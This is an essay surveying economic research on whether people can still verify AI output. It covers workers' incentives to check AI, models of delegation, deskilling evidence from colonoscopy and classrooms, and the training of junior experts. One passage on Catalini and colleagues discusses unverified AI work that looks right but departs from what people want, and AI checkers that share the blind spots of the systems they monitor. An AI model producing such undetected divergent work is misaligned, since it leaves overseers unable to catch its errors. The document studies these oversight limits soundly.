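Something similar happened on Stack Overflow in the year after ChatGPT's release. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found that people who had mostly asked questions began to ask less and answer more. Their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers but had a larger share accepted. An answer copied from ChatGPT adds to the number of posts without providing an independent check of ChatGPT's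 output.

*Who Enters the Record* (Kovalenko and Lukyanov, 2026) gives an extreme theoretical example. An archive starts with one recommendation, charges people to read it, and records only what its customers then decide. People with strong evidence of their own don't pay, so the archive never records their decisions. The customers have weaker evidence, so they all follow the recommendation. Recording their decisions adds no information to the archive, however many it records.

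Knowledge can also survive when contributions stop, because new posts add to an existing stock of general knowledge. Stack Overflow still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and an explanation of how to sort a list will remain useful for a long time. Only what goes out of date needs replacing, so the loss of new posts should matter most for new tools, which the archive covers barely or not at all.

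Official documentation may fill some of that gap. PPC Land reports that Google has given AI assistants access to about 40 million pages of such documentation, with daily updates. But a company has less reason to publicise its product's faults than a frustrated user does, so official documentation may not replace the findings that matter most for checking.

None of these studies measured whether people can tell when AI is wrong. The backlog on Korean Wikipedia shows that reviewing had become scarce, but not how many errors got through. To measure the ability to spot AI errors, researchers could give programmers AI answers, some with known faults, and count how many faults they catch using only their own knowledge and public sources. Repeating the test each year, with faults of similar difficulty and programmers of similar experience, would show whether the catch rate was falling. Each programmer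 would have to record a verdict before seeing anyone else's, to keep the verdicts independent.

The researchers would also need to compare topics to learn whether missing posts were the cause. Comparing popular programming languages with rare ones could mislead, because the popular ones lost the most posts but also have the largest archives. Comparing equally new tools, some with active public forums and some without, would be fairer. Researchers could also track how long news of a fault takes to spread from the user who finds it to other users. If people still caught faults and warned one another just as quickly, the fall in posting would have done little harm to society's ability to check AI.

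## When is it worth a worker's while to check AI output?

News of an AI's mistake can't spread until somebody notices the mistake. That usually falls to the worker who uses the AI's answer, and she has to decide each time whether looking for errors is worth the trouble. Checking pays for her when

error rate × chance of catching an error × her own loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer uses AI to write software updates. The AI gets 5% of them wrong, and she catches 60% of the faulty ones if she checks. Each faulty update that gets through costs her $200 in repairs and lost reputation, and each check takes $4 worth of her time. Checking saves her 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 per update on average, so she checks. If a better AI gets only 3% of the updates wrong, checking saves her $3.60, which is less than the time is worth, so she stops.

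With the better AI and no checks, 3% of updates reach users with faults, up from 2% with the old AI and her checks. Because she used to catch 60% of the errors, updates improve after she stops checking only if the AI's error rate has fallen by more than 60%.

Stopping can still be efficient because her time also has value, but that depends on how much of the loss she bears. Suppose each fault also costs her employer 300 and people outside the firm, such as those whose data leaks, another 500.

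| Whose losses count | Loss per fault | Checking pays if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's | 200 | 3.33% |
| The programmer's and her employer's | 500 | 1.33% |
| Everyone's | 1,000 | 0.67% |

If the AI's error rate is below 0.67%, checking its output costs more than it saves everyone combined. Between 0.67% and 3.33%, checking is worth the cost to everyone combined but not to the worker herself, so she doesn't check. She therefore stops checking when the AI with a 5% error rate is replaced by the one with a 3% error rate. She gains 2 per update from the change, while everyone else together loses 8.

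### Doing, delegating and checking

The programmer could also write the updates herself. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand.

In their main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right at no cost. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Her employer gains 14 or loses 12, and also bears 30% of the cost of her effort, for instance by paying more for a heavier workload. If she puts effort s into checking, it costs her s and catches an AI error with probability

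2αs / (1 + 2αs)

where α is her verification reliability, meaning how good she is at spotting the AI's errors.

Suppose the effort of doing the task by hand lowers her payoff by 3. Her expected payoff is then 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3 = 1.5. If she delegates without checking, it is 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. The table also shows the employer's payoff and two workers who check.

| What the worker does | Tasks done right | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
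|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks (reliability 0.25) | 68% | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Delegates and checks (reliability 1) | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

A worker whose reliability is below about 0.19 doesn't check at all, because even a little checking isn't worth the effort to her. A worker with a reliability of 1 chooses an effort of about 0.65 and catches 56% of the AI's errors, and she and the AI together do better than either would alone. Workers in between do some checking, but not enough for the employer, who is worse off than before the AI unless the worker's reliability is above about 0.37.

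The worker knows exactly how accurate the AI is and how good she is at checking it. She doesn't have to be lazy or trust the AI too much for any of this to happen. In an extension where workers overestimate the AI, the harm to employers is more widespread.

Huang and colleagues show how one could fit the model to real data, using a clinician who looked for 14 conditions in each of 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician got every condition right in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14. This resembles a weak checker saving effort but losing accuracy, though a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues present the example as an illustration, not a test.

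### Why behaviour can change suddenly

Doing the task by hand instead of delegating it raises the worker's chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.4 to her. A weak checker therefore works by hand if that costs her less than 1.4 and delegates if it costs more. If her cost rises from 1.3 to 1.5, she goes from delegating nothing to delegating everything, and her employer's payoff drops from 7.1 to 4.9.

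The worker switches to delegating all her tasks at once because they are alike, so if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating the rest is too. If each further increase in delegation were harder to fit into her work, she would delegate only some tasks at first and more later. Once she delegates, the effort she puts into checking rises gradually from zero as her reliability passes the threshold.

Because of these switches, a worker who gets better at checking can leave her employer worse off. For example, a fast worker, for whom doing the task by hand costs only 1, works by hand when her checking reliability is 0.35, and her employer's payoff is 7.2. At 0.36 she delegates and checks, and the payoff falls to 7.0. The improvement has so far only made delegating attractive to her.

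A more accurate AI can lead to more mistakes. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a fast worker who is very bad at checking stops working by hand and delegates everything. Her payoff rises from 3.5 to 3.8, but the share of tasks done right falls from 75% to 70% and her employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

### When good advice ends the search too early

People can also get advice before they gather evidence, as when a doctor sees an AI's risk score and then decides which tests to order. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a fully rational person in this position.

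In one example, 10% of patients have a severe illness and gain 3 from treatment, 30% have a mild one and gain 1, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3 if treated. Without AI, the doctor orders tests that cost her 0.244 per patient on average. Her treatment decisions are then worth 0.364 per patient, which leaves 0.120 after the cost of testing.

Now an AI identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 per patient overall. Treatment would harm twice as many of the other patients as it would help, and finding the ones it would help is no longer worth the cost of testing, so she stops testing and treats none of them. Her decisions are now worth 17.6% less, but she is better off because she has no testing costs, and her net payoff rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

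This is an improvement if the cost of testing matters as much to society as the patients' health does, but it is a loss for the patients, who don't bear that cost. An AI that identified all three groups would make the decisions worth 0.600, so decisions can get worse and then better as advice becomes more informative.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of testing costs, advice can't make a rational person's decisions worse on average if there are only two possible truths, such as ill or healthy. With three, it can, because advice that answers one question may remove the person's reason to investigate another.

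### What should the AI reveal?

If confident advice discourages effort, a designer might try garbling it, or deliberately adding noise to make it less informative. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two online experiments to find out what an AI should reveal. They paid about 3,500 members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and many also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

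People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as equally likely to be true or false. Statements that are easy for an AI may be easy for people too, so the second experiment also compared showing the AI's estimate with hiding it. Showing it cut the average time per statement from 48 to 45 seconds, and the share of statements for which people used outside sources from 69% to 63%. The evidence people gathered themselves became barely less accurate overall, but about three percentage points less accurate on statements the AI rated as probably false.

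| Who decides | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

Garbling the AI's advice would not have helped here, because people gained more from precise advice than they lost by making less effort. It might help where precise advice reduces effort more. Agarwal and colleagues mention an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which more precise advice cut effort by nearly 40% and people did better with a less precise AI.

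Hiding the AI's estimate from the people who handled the uncertain statements reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that an organisation can sometimes keep human judgements independent of the AI with almost no loss of accuracy. But under this arrangement nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident, so its confident mistakes go unnoticed.

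The experiment also shows that checking can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which the checking rule and Huang and colleagues' model both assume never happens. When the AI was fairly confident, participants would have done better by following it. They gave its advice roughly the right weight but trusted their own evidence too much. Evidence from other tasks also suggests that relying on a stronger AI is often sensible. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools many experiments, found that people working with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger than the people, but not when the people were stronger.

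Better AI makes human checks less useful for this task. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search got 86.4% of a sample of the statements right without human help. Agarwal and colleagues predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw the model's estimates and made every decision, and rise to 86.7% if people decided only the 14% of statements where its confidence was lowest. The model's real error rate is probably lower than measured, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes they examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

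*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that these predictions assume a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI reports. That is a reasonable approximation if people and the AI know different things, and in this experiment their judgements were only weakly correlated. It may fail for a radiologist and an AI that examine the same scan. The participants were also amateurs, who may be worse than professionals at knowing when to overrule an AI.

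### When AI can do more than people can afford to check

Catalini and colleagues extend the problem from one worker to the whole economy. They give each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

A programmer can see some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad. Experience makes verification faster because an expert can often foresee the outcome. But experts also charge more, so hiring a better one doesn't always make verification cheaper.

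Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. They can afford to verify it when that costs less than the amount they are willing to spend on safety. This gives four kinds of task, with the names that Catalini and colleagues use:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

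Suppose AI can cheaply do the easiest 40% of tasks and people can afford to verify the easiest 50%. People can then verify all of the AI's work. If computing power doubles, AI can cheaply do the easiest 80%, but people can still afford to verify only the easiest 50%. The 30% of tasks that AI can cheaply do but people can't afford to verify are now in the runaway risk zone.

The measurability gap, as Catalini and colleagues define it, is the share of tasks AI can do minus the share people can verify. It can be misleading when the two shares cover different tasks. If AI can do 40% of tasks and people can verify 50%, but only 10% are in both groups, the gap is minus 10 percentage points even though 30% of tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the risk comes from these unverified tasks.

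A firm has reason to use AI for such tasks if its own expected loss from errors is smaller than what it saves. It keeps the savings, while other people bear part of the losses. The paper uses the name "Trojan Horse" externality for unverified AI work that looks right but isn't what people wanted:

harmful unverified work = AI work × unverified share × share that departs from what people wanted

In the example with doubled computing power, 30 of every 80 automated tasks are unverified. If a tenth of those go against what people want, about 4% of the AI's work is harmful and unverified. Unverified work is therefore much less dangerous when the AI rarely departs from what people want.

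Catalini and colleagues prove that as computing power grows without limit, AI becomes able to do every task cheaply, while the share of tasks that people can afford to verify stays limited by their experience, wages, budgets and how quickly errors show. This follows almost immediately from the model's two formulas, because computing power appears only in the one for the cost to automate. The paper assumes these formulas and takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given. The proof therefore doesn't establish that verification has to fall behind in the real economy.

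MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". But in the paper's own formula, the cost to verify falls if people become more experienced or errors show sooner, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in both. They also warn that experience may decline as AI takes over the work beginners learn from.

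If AI could reliably check AI, growing computing power would make verification cheaper as well, and the gap could close. Catalini and colleagues assume instead that AI systems checked by other AI drift away from what people want much faster than those checked by people, because the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. Researchers have found correlated errors in language models, which supports the direction of this assumption, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

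### What a contract can fix

Suppose a weak checker's effort in working by hand counts as a loss of 3 to her. If she starts delegating, she gains 1.6 and her employer loses 1.7. The employer could offer her 1.65 more to do the task by hand, which would leave both slightly better off than if she delegated. Such a conflict is not an externality once they have agreed on terms that account for it.

A bonus for success would be a clumsy way to get this worker to work by hand. Working by hand makes her only ten percentage points more likely to succeed, so the bonus would have to be at least 16 to make up for her effort, which is more than the 14 her employer gains from a success. The employer could recover the money by cutting her basic pay, but her income would then depend heavily on luck.

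Paying for the checking itself can work better. If the employer pays 0.2 per unit of checking effort, a worker with a reliability of 0.25 raises her effort from 0.29 to 0.56, and the employer's payoff rises from 5.6 to 6.0 even after paying her. But the employer has to be able to tell real checking from a show of checking. Huang and colleagues also find that the benefit varies with the worker's abilities.

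Harm to third parties is harder to fix. Suppose the programmer's AI now gets 1% of updates wrong. A check costs 4 and saves her and her employer a total of 3, so even their best possible contract wouldn't require it. The check would also save people outside the firm 3, which makes it worthwhile overall, but they have no say in the contract. They could offer to pay for the check, but a large group of strangers would face the free rider problem.

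Liability rules can make the firm pay for the harm its faults cause, which gives it a reason to pay the programmer to check. These rules don't reward the firm for what other firms learn from her checks, so even a firm that pays for all the harm it causes may check too little, as the clinics did.

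## Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

Whether checking AI output is worthwhile for a worker depends partly on how well she spots errors. That ability is fixed in the models of checking, but people keep their skills by using them, and a worker who hands more of her work to an AI gets less practice.

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice. A beginner who relies on AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, add a third possibility, "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that looks like real competence.

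Checking AI depends more on the ability to judge work than on the ability to do it, so it also matters which ability people lose. A programmer may forget how to write a sorting routine and still see at once that one is wrong.

### A gain that turns into a loss

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker who can delegate part of her work to an AI:

output = (1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u

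Here S is her skill, measured by what she produces without AI, and u is the share of the work she delegates. What the AI contributes regardless of her skill is a, while b is how much her skill improves the AI-assisted work. The c makes each further bit of delegation less productive than the last. Her skill moves gradually towards

potential × (1 − u)

so a worker with a potential of 1 who always delegates 30% of her work ends up with a skill of 0.7.

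Suppose her potential is 1, a is 1, and b and c are both 0.5. She starts at her full potential and always delegates the share of work that maximises her output today, which is 1 − S/2. At first she delegates half her work, and her output rises from 1 to 1.125. As her skill then fades, delegating becomes more attractive and she practises even less. The table uses the speed of learning and forgetting from most of Caosun and Aral's examples. At that speed, a worker who gave up AI would regain half of her lost skill in about 2.3 years.

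| Years with AI | Skill (output if the AI is unavailable) | Share delegated | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 57% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 63% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 76% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 89% | 0.62 |
| Long run | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |

Her output drops below its original level after about 15 months. Eventually she delegates everything and produces half of what she did before, even though delegating less on any given day would have reduced her output that day.

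These numbers are invented to illustrate the trap. In this example, any lasting delegation to the AI lowers long-run output. A worker who started at full skill and discounted the future at less than 30% a year would do best by never using the AI.

### When does AI use pay permanently?

For a worker with a potential of 1, delegating a fixed share u for good changes her long-run output by

u × [(1 − u)(a + b − 2) + u(a − c − 1)]

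Delegating a little benefits her in the long run only if a + b is greater than 2. Each unit of work she hands over yields a + b instead of 1, a gain of a + b − 1, but the lost practice eventually reduces the total yield of the work she still does herself by 1. Delegating everything benefits her only if a − c is greater than 1, that is, if the AI alone outperforms her at her best. Unless at least one of these conditions holds, no amount of delegation leaves her permanently better off.

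If b were 1.5 in the example instead of 0.5, the worker's own knowledge would make the AI much more useful. Delegating a quarter of her work would then permanently raise her output by about 6%, but delegating more than half would still lower it in the long run.

A better AI can leave a short-sighted worker less productive. When b and c are both 0.5, she doesn't use an AI with an a of 0.5, and her output stays at 1. Her long-run output falls to 0.63 when a is 0.75 and to 0.5 when a is 1. It recovers as a rises further, and once a exceeds 1.5 she is permanently better off. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models users who ignore the effect on their skills and also finds that more proficient AI can reduce productivity. The harm in the example comes from AI that is good enough to displace practice but not to replace the worker. As AI improves, more jobs should move past that stage.

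Caosun and Aral suggest that experienced doctors with diagnostic AI would gain permanently, while entry-level financial analysts who let a language model write their drafts would lose. These are illustrations, because nobody has measured a, b and c for either job. They also assume that using AI always reduces practice, which leaves out AI that teaches. Like the knowledge-collapse model, their model leaves out new skills that might replace the lost ones.

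### Do experienced professionals get worse?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without the AI. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

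But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection also fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, and unusually high figures tend to fall back by chance.

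The results with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. The low figure could be explained by later patients having fewer adenomas, but also by doctors having become less attentive.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

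| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse after using AI than before. But the trial wasn't precise enough to rule out a fall to about 23% among the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also hadn't measurably benefited from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

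Both studies could be right. When their unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. If it does, the Polish doctors may have lost attention more than skill, because someone used to the AI's help may watch less closely on days without it. That would still harm patients, but it should be much quicker to reverse than a real loss of ability.

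Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using AI. The doctors who were already good at finding adenomas learned faster. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some deskilling.

The evidence is limited for medicine as a whole. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed how AI affects doctors' diagnoses and cited only the Polish study as evidence of lost skill. He concluded that existing research doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

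Disuse over many years can erode a skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No study of today's AI has lasted nearly that long.

### Do beginners fail to learn?

Experiments on beginners are easier to interpret, because researchers can decide at random who gets AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot that would supply answers, some with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem, and some without AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, summarises the results:

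| | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Practising with the chatbot left students worse at mathematics than practising alone would have. The guided tutor avoided this harm, but its large advantage during practice didn't carry over to the exam either. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools worked well.

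Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a code library that was new to them. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Lenharo. Since nobody knew the library beforehand, this is a failure to learn, not deskilling. The quiz came straight after one task, so it can't show whether the engineers who used the assistant would have caught up with more experience.

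How people used the AI also mattered. Caosun and Aral report that in Shen and Tamkin's study, delegating the work caused the loss, and thinking actively about the work partly prevented it. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes the same pattern in studies of programmers and students, where those who delegated entirely to AI understood less, while some other ways of using it preserved learning.

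Beginners can also learn from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-service agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. Tsipursky reports that agents kept some of their gains during AI outages, and that the less experienced ones had begun to communicate more like the best agents. This result counts against Caosun and Aral's assumption that using AI always erodes skill, since they list customer-service scripting among the jobs where workers would eventually delegate everything and become less productive.

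There are similar signs in medicine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study compared only six doctors and used existing records instead of assigning the training at random.

Older technology gives some grounds for optimism too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do both.

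The customer-service agents may have learned because they still had to handle the conversation. They read a suggestion, decided whether to use it, and saw how the customer reacted. A student who copies a solution skips the reasoning the exercise was meant to train and may get no feedback. Tsipursky proposes this explanation but notes that neither study tested it.

The same AI could do no harm to a team's experienced members but prevent its beginners from ever catching up. In Caosun and Aral's model, when b is below 1, less skilled workers gain more from delegating and so delegate more. In one example, where workers have a potential of 5, those who start with a skill above about 1.67 use little or no AI and eventually reach their full potential. Those who start below it delegate more and more until they have no skill left, even though they foresee this and choose what is best for them.

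### Can people judge work they no longer do?

The engineers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did particularly badly on quiz questions about diagnosing errors in code. This is more worrying than if they had only forgotten some commands, because people need that ability to check AI-written programs.

In colonoscopy, checking the AI takes nearly the same skill as doing the task, because a doctor can notice that the AI has missed a growth only by spotting it herself. In other work, a person can be good at checking without being good at the task. An editor who rarely writes may still judge writing well, because she practises judging every day. AI users get that practice only if they examine the output.

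Better AI can make such practice rarer. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose workers must take over when its AI fails. If the AI rarely fails, the workers get little practice at taking over, so the firm has to involve them more in ordinary cases to maintain their skill, which reduces output in the short run. If the firm waits until failures are frequent enough to justify the lost output, its workers may no longer be able to handle them.

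People can also fail to catch an AI's mistake without having lost any skill. Tsipursky describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did realistic consulting tasks. On one problem the researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong, people with AI were 19% less likely to find the right answer than people without it. They had used the AI only briefly, so they probably trusted it too much on that occasion. Sánchez cites a trial in which AI errors misled even doctors trained to use AI.

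Errors caused by misplaced trust in AI should disappear when someone works without it, but errors caused by lost skill should remain. Testing people only while they use AI can't separate these causes. Testing them only without AI can miss misplaced trust, since someone who does well alone may still accept a convincing AI mistake. Researchers therefore need to test people both with and without AI, over much longer periods than they have so far. Caosun and Aral propose that firms randomly assign workers different amounts of AI use and measure their independent performance every six months.

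### Do people see the loss coming?

Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills. But a doctor can't tell from a general worry how much of her own skill she is losing, or whether using AI is worth it.

Everyday experience may mislead workers about what they gain and lose by using AI. They may not notice how much thinking they have handed over, according to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioural study, found that tasks can feel shorter with AI because they take less effort. People who overestimate the time they save will use AI too much, even if they know how much skill they lose by using it. Tsim and colleagues cite research in which people who relied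 more on AI got worse at detecting its errors but remained just as confident.

None of these studies compared people's predictions of their own future skill with what happened. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* assumes that users ignore the long-run effect entirely and argues that the evidence supports this. The survey suggests that this assumption is too strong, at least for doctors and nurses. People probably expect some loss but misjudge its size.

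Whether information would help workers depends on how much they foresee. The worker who ended up producing half as much delegated too much because she looked only at today's output. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, her output over time is worth 27% less to her than if she had never used AI. A test of her unaided skill after the first year would have shown a 14% drop, even though her output with AI was still slightly above its original level.

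But people may also accept the loss knowingly. Suppose a is 1.4 and the other numbers stay the same. If a worker delegates 60% of her work from now on, her output jumps from 1 to 1.36 and then declines to 0.94, which is lower than before AI. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, though, the early gains outweigh the later losses, and her output over time is worth 4.5% more to her than it would be without AI.

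Caosun and Aral call this outcome a steady-state loss and reserve "augmentation trap" for cases where AI leaves the worker worse off over her whole career, by her own assessment. A worker who foresees the consequences and chooses her own AI use can't fall into the trap, because she could always have chosen not to use AI. If she also bears the whole loss, her choice creates no externality.

### When others depend on the skill

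Workers often don't decide how much to delegate to AI. A manager may set targets that a worker can meet only by using AI heavily, and may leave before the loss of skill becomes visible. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay for three years has a worker delegate 26% of her work, while the worker, planning for ten years, would have chosen 14%. The manager's choice leaves the worker about 14% less skilled in the long run.

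She may also value her skill for reasons that don't matter to her employer, such as being able to get a job elsewhere. Caosun and Aral expect an engineer in a city with many employers to resist work that erodes her skills, while an engineer in a company town has less reason and less power to do so. The firm can ignore her loss of skill unless she can bargain or leave, in which case it has to take some of the loss into account, for instance by paying her more.

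Reliance on AI can also harm the organisation. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the main scenario, the firm loses only 1.5% of its output by 2035, but its capacity to do the work that AI can't yet handle falls by 41%. These figures depend on Catrinescu's assumption that the firm's AI takes over the tasks through which juniors would have become experts. On that assumption, a firm's accounts could look healthy while the firm became much less able to cope with something new.

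People outside the firm can lose too. Patients rely on a doctor's unaided skill when the AI is down or makes a mistake, and her juniors learn from it. We can add such benefits to the example of the worker who knowingly delegated 60% of her work. Her private gain was small compared with the skill she gave up, so the loss to other people would cancel it out if each unit of her skill were worth 0.1 a year to them, a tenth of what it produces in her own unaided work. At that value, the best fixed share for everyone together would be 30%. At 0.2 or more, it would be zero.

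For many skills, such as long division, the value to others of someone keeping the skill is probably close to zero. The value is likely to be higher where AI errors are hard to notice and few people can still find them. It also depends on whether others keep the skill. Doctors at one hospital who can no longer read scans unaided can ask colleagues elsewhere for a second opinion, unless doctors at every hospital lose the ability at once. Caosun and Aral point out that no single firm has an incentive to prevent such a widespread loss.

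## Who will pay to train the next experts?

Doctors who keep their skills will still retire, and somebody has to train their successors. Much of that training happens at work. A young lawyer can learn from a textbook what a contract must contain, but she learns to sense that a clause will cause trouble by working next to someone who already can. Economists call skills that people can't fully write down "tacit knowledge". Passing it on takes experts' time, and juniors have traditionally done routine work in return. AI can now do much of this work, so beginners will increasingly need time set aside for practice that used to come with the job, as Catalini and colleagues point out.

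### How juniors pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker distinguished firm-specific training from general training. Firm-specific training, such as learning a company's own filing system, is useful only to the employer who provides it. The employer can safely pay for it, because no rival will offer the worker more money for it. General training, such as learning to read a balance sheet, is useful to rivals too. If a bank spends $100,000 on training an analyst, a competitor that spent nothing on her can afford to offer her a higher salary. Economists call this the poaching problem, and it makes firms reluctant to pay for general training.

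Poaching alone doesn't necessarily cause a shortage, because the trainee benefits from general training and could pay for it herself. But few people at the start of a career have the money, and it's hard for them to borrow it because a lender can't repossess a skill. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, gives the example of a novice who promises to repay a master chef after the training. Once the novice has learned everything, he can open his own restaurant without repaying the chef.

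Selling a share of one's future earnings has a different drawback, as it gives a person less reason to work hard. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, told Epoch AI, a research group, that professional football may be an exception, since a club can collect a transfer fee for a player it trained. Loans are also available for some business degrees, but many student loans depend on government guarantees.

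Professional firms get round these problems by having juniors do useful work while they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano writes that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts. The associate accepts a lower wage in return for learning, and the firm recovers the cost of training her before she can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, her work covers much less of that cost.

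Firms pay for some general training when workers can't easily leave. Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, list reasons economists have given for this, including weak competition for workers and rivals who can't tell how well trained someone is. Their own explanation is that juniors stay because they have more to learn.

### When is a junior still worth training?

In Garicano and Rayo's original model, which has no AI, a firm can teach a junior as fast as it likes, and she can leave at any time with whatever she has learned. If it taught her everything on the first day, she would have no reason to stay. So the firm teaches her slowly and keeps everything she produces in the meantime. (Real juniors get a wage, but less than their work is worth.) She stays as long as the knowledge still to come is worth more than the income she could earn by leaving now.

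Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces 100 a year, and both sides discount the future at a continuous rate of 10% a year. A junior who is one year from finishing will stay only if she could produce no more than about 90 a year on her own. Ten years from finishing, the limit is about 37. The firm therefore lets her output grow at 10% a year, which exactly offsets the discounting, so each year of training is worth as much to the firm today as the first:

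value to the firm = junior's starting output × years of training

Longer training gives the firm more years of the junior's work, but she has to start at a lower level. Five years of training would be worth 303 to the firm, ten years 368, and twenty years 271. The best length is ten years, with the junior starting at 100/e, or about 37 (e is about 2.718). A different discount rate would change the best number of years but not the starting level. The firm gives her this starting knowledge for free because she can't pay for it yet.

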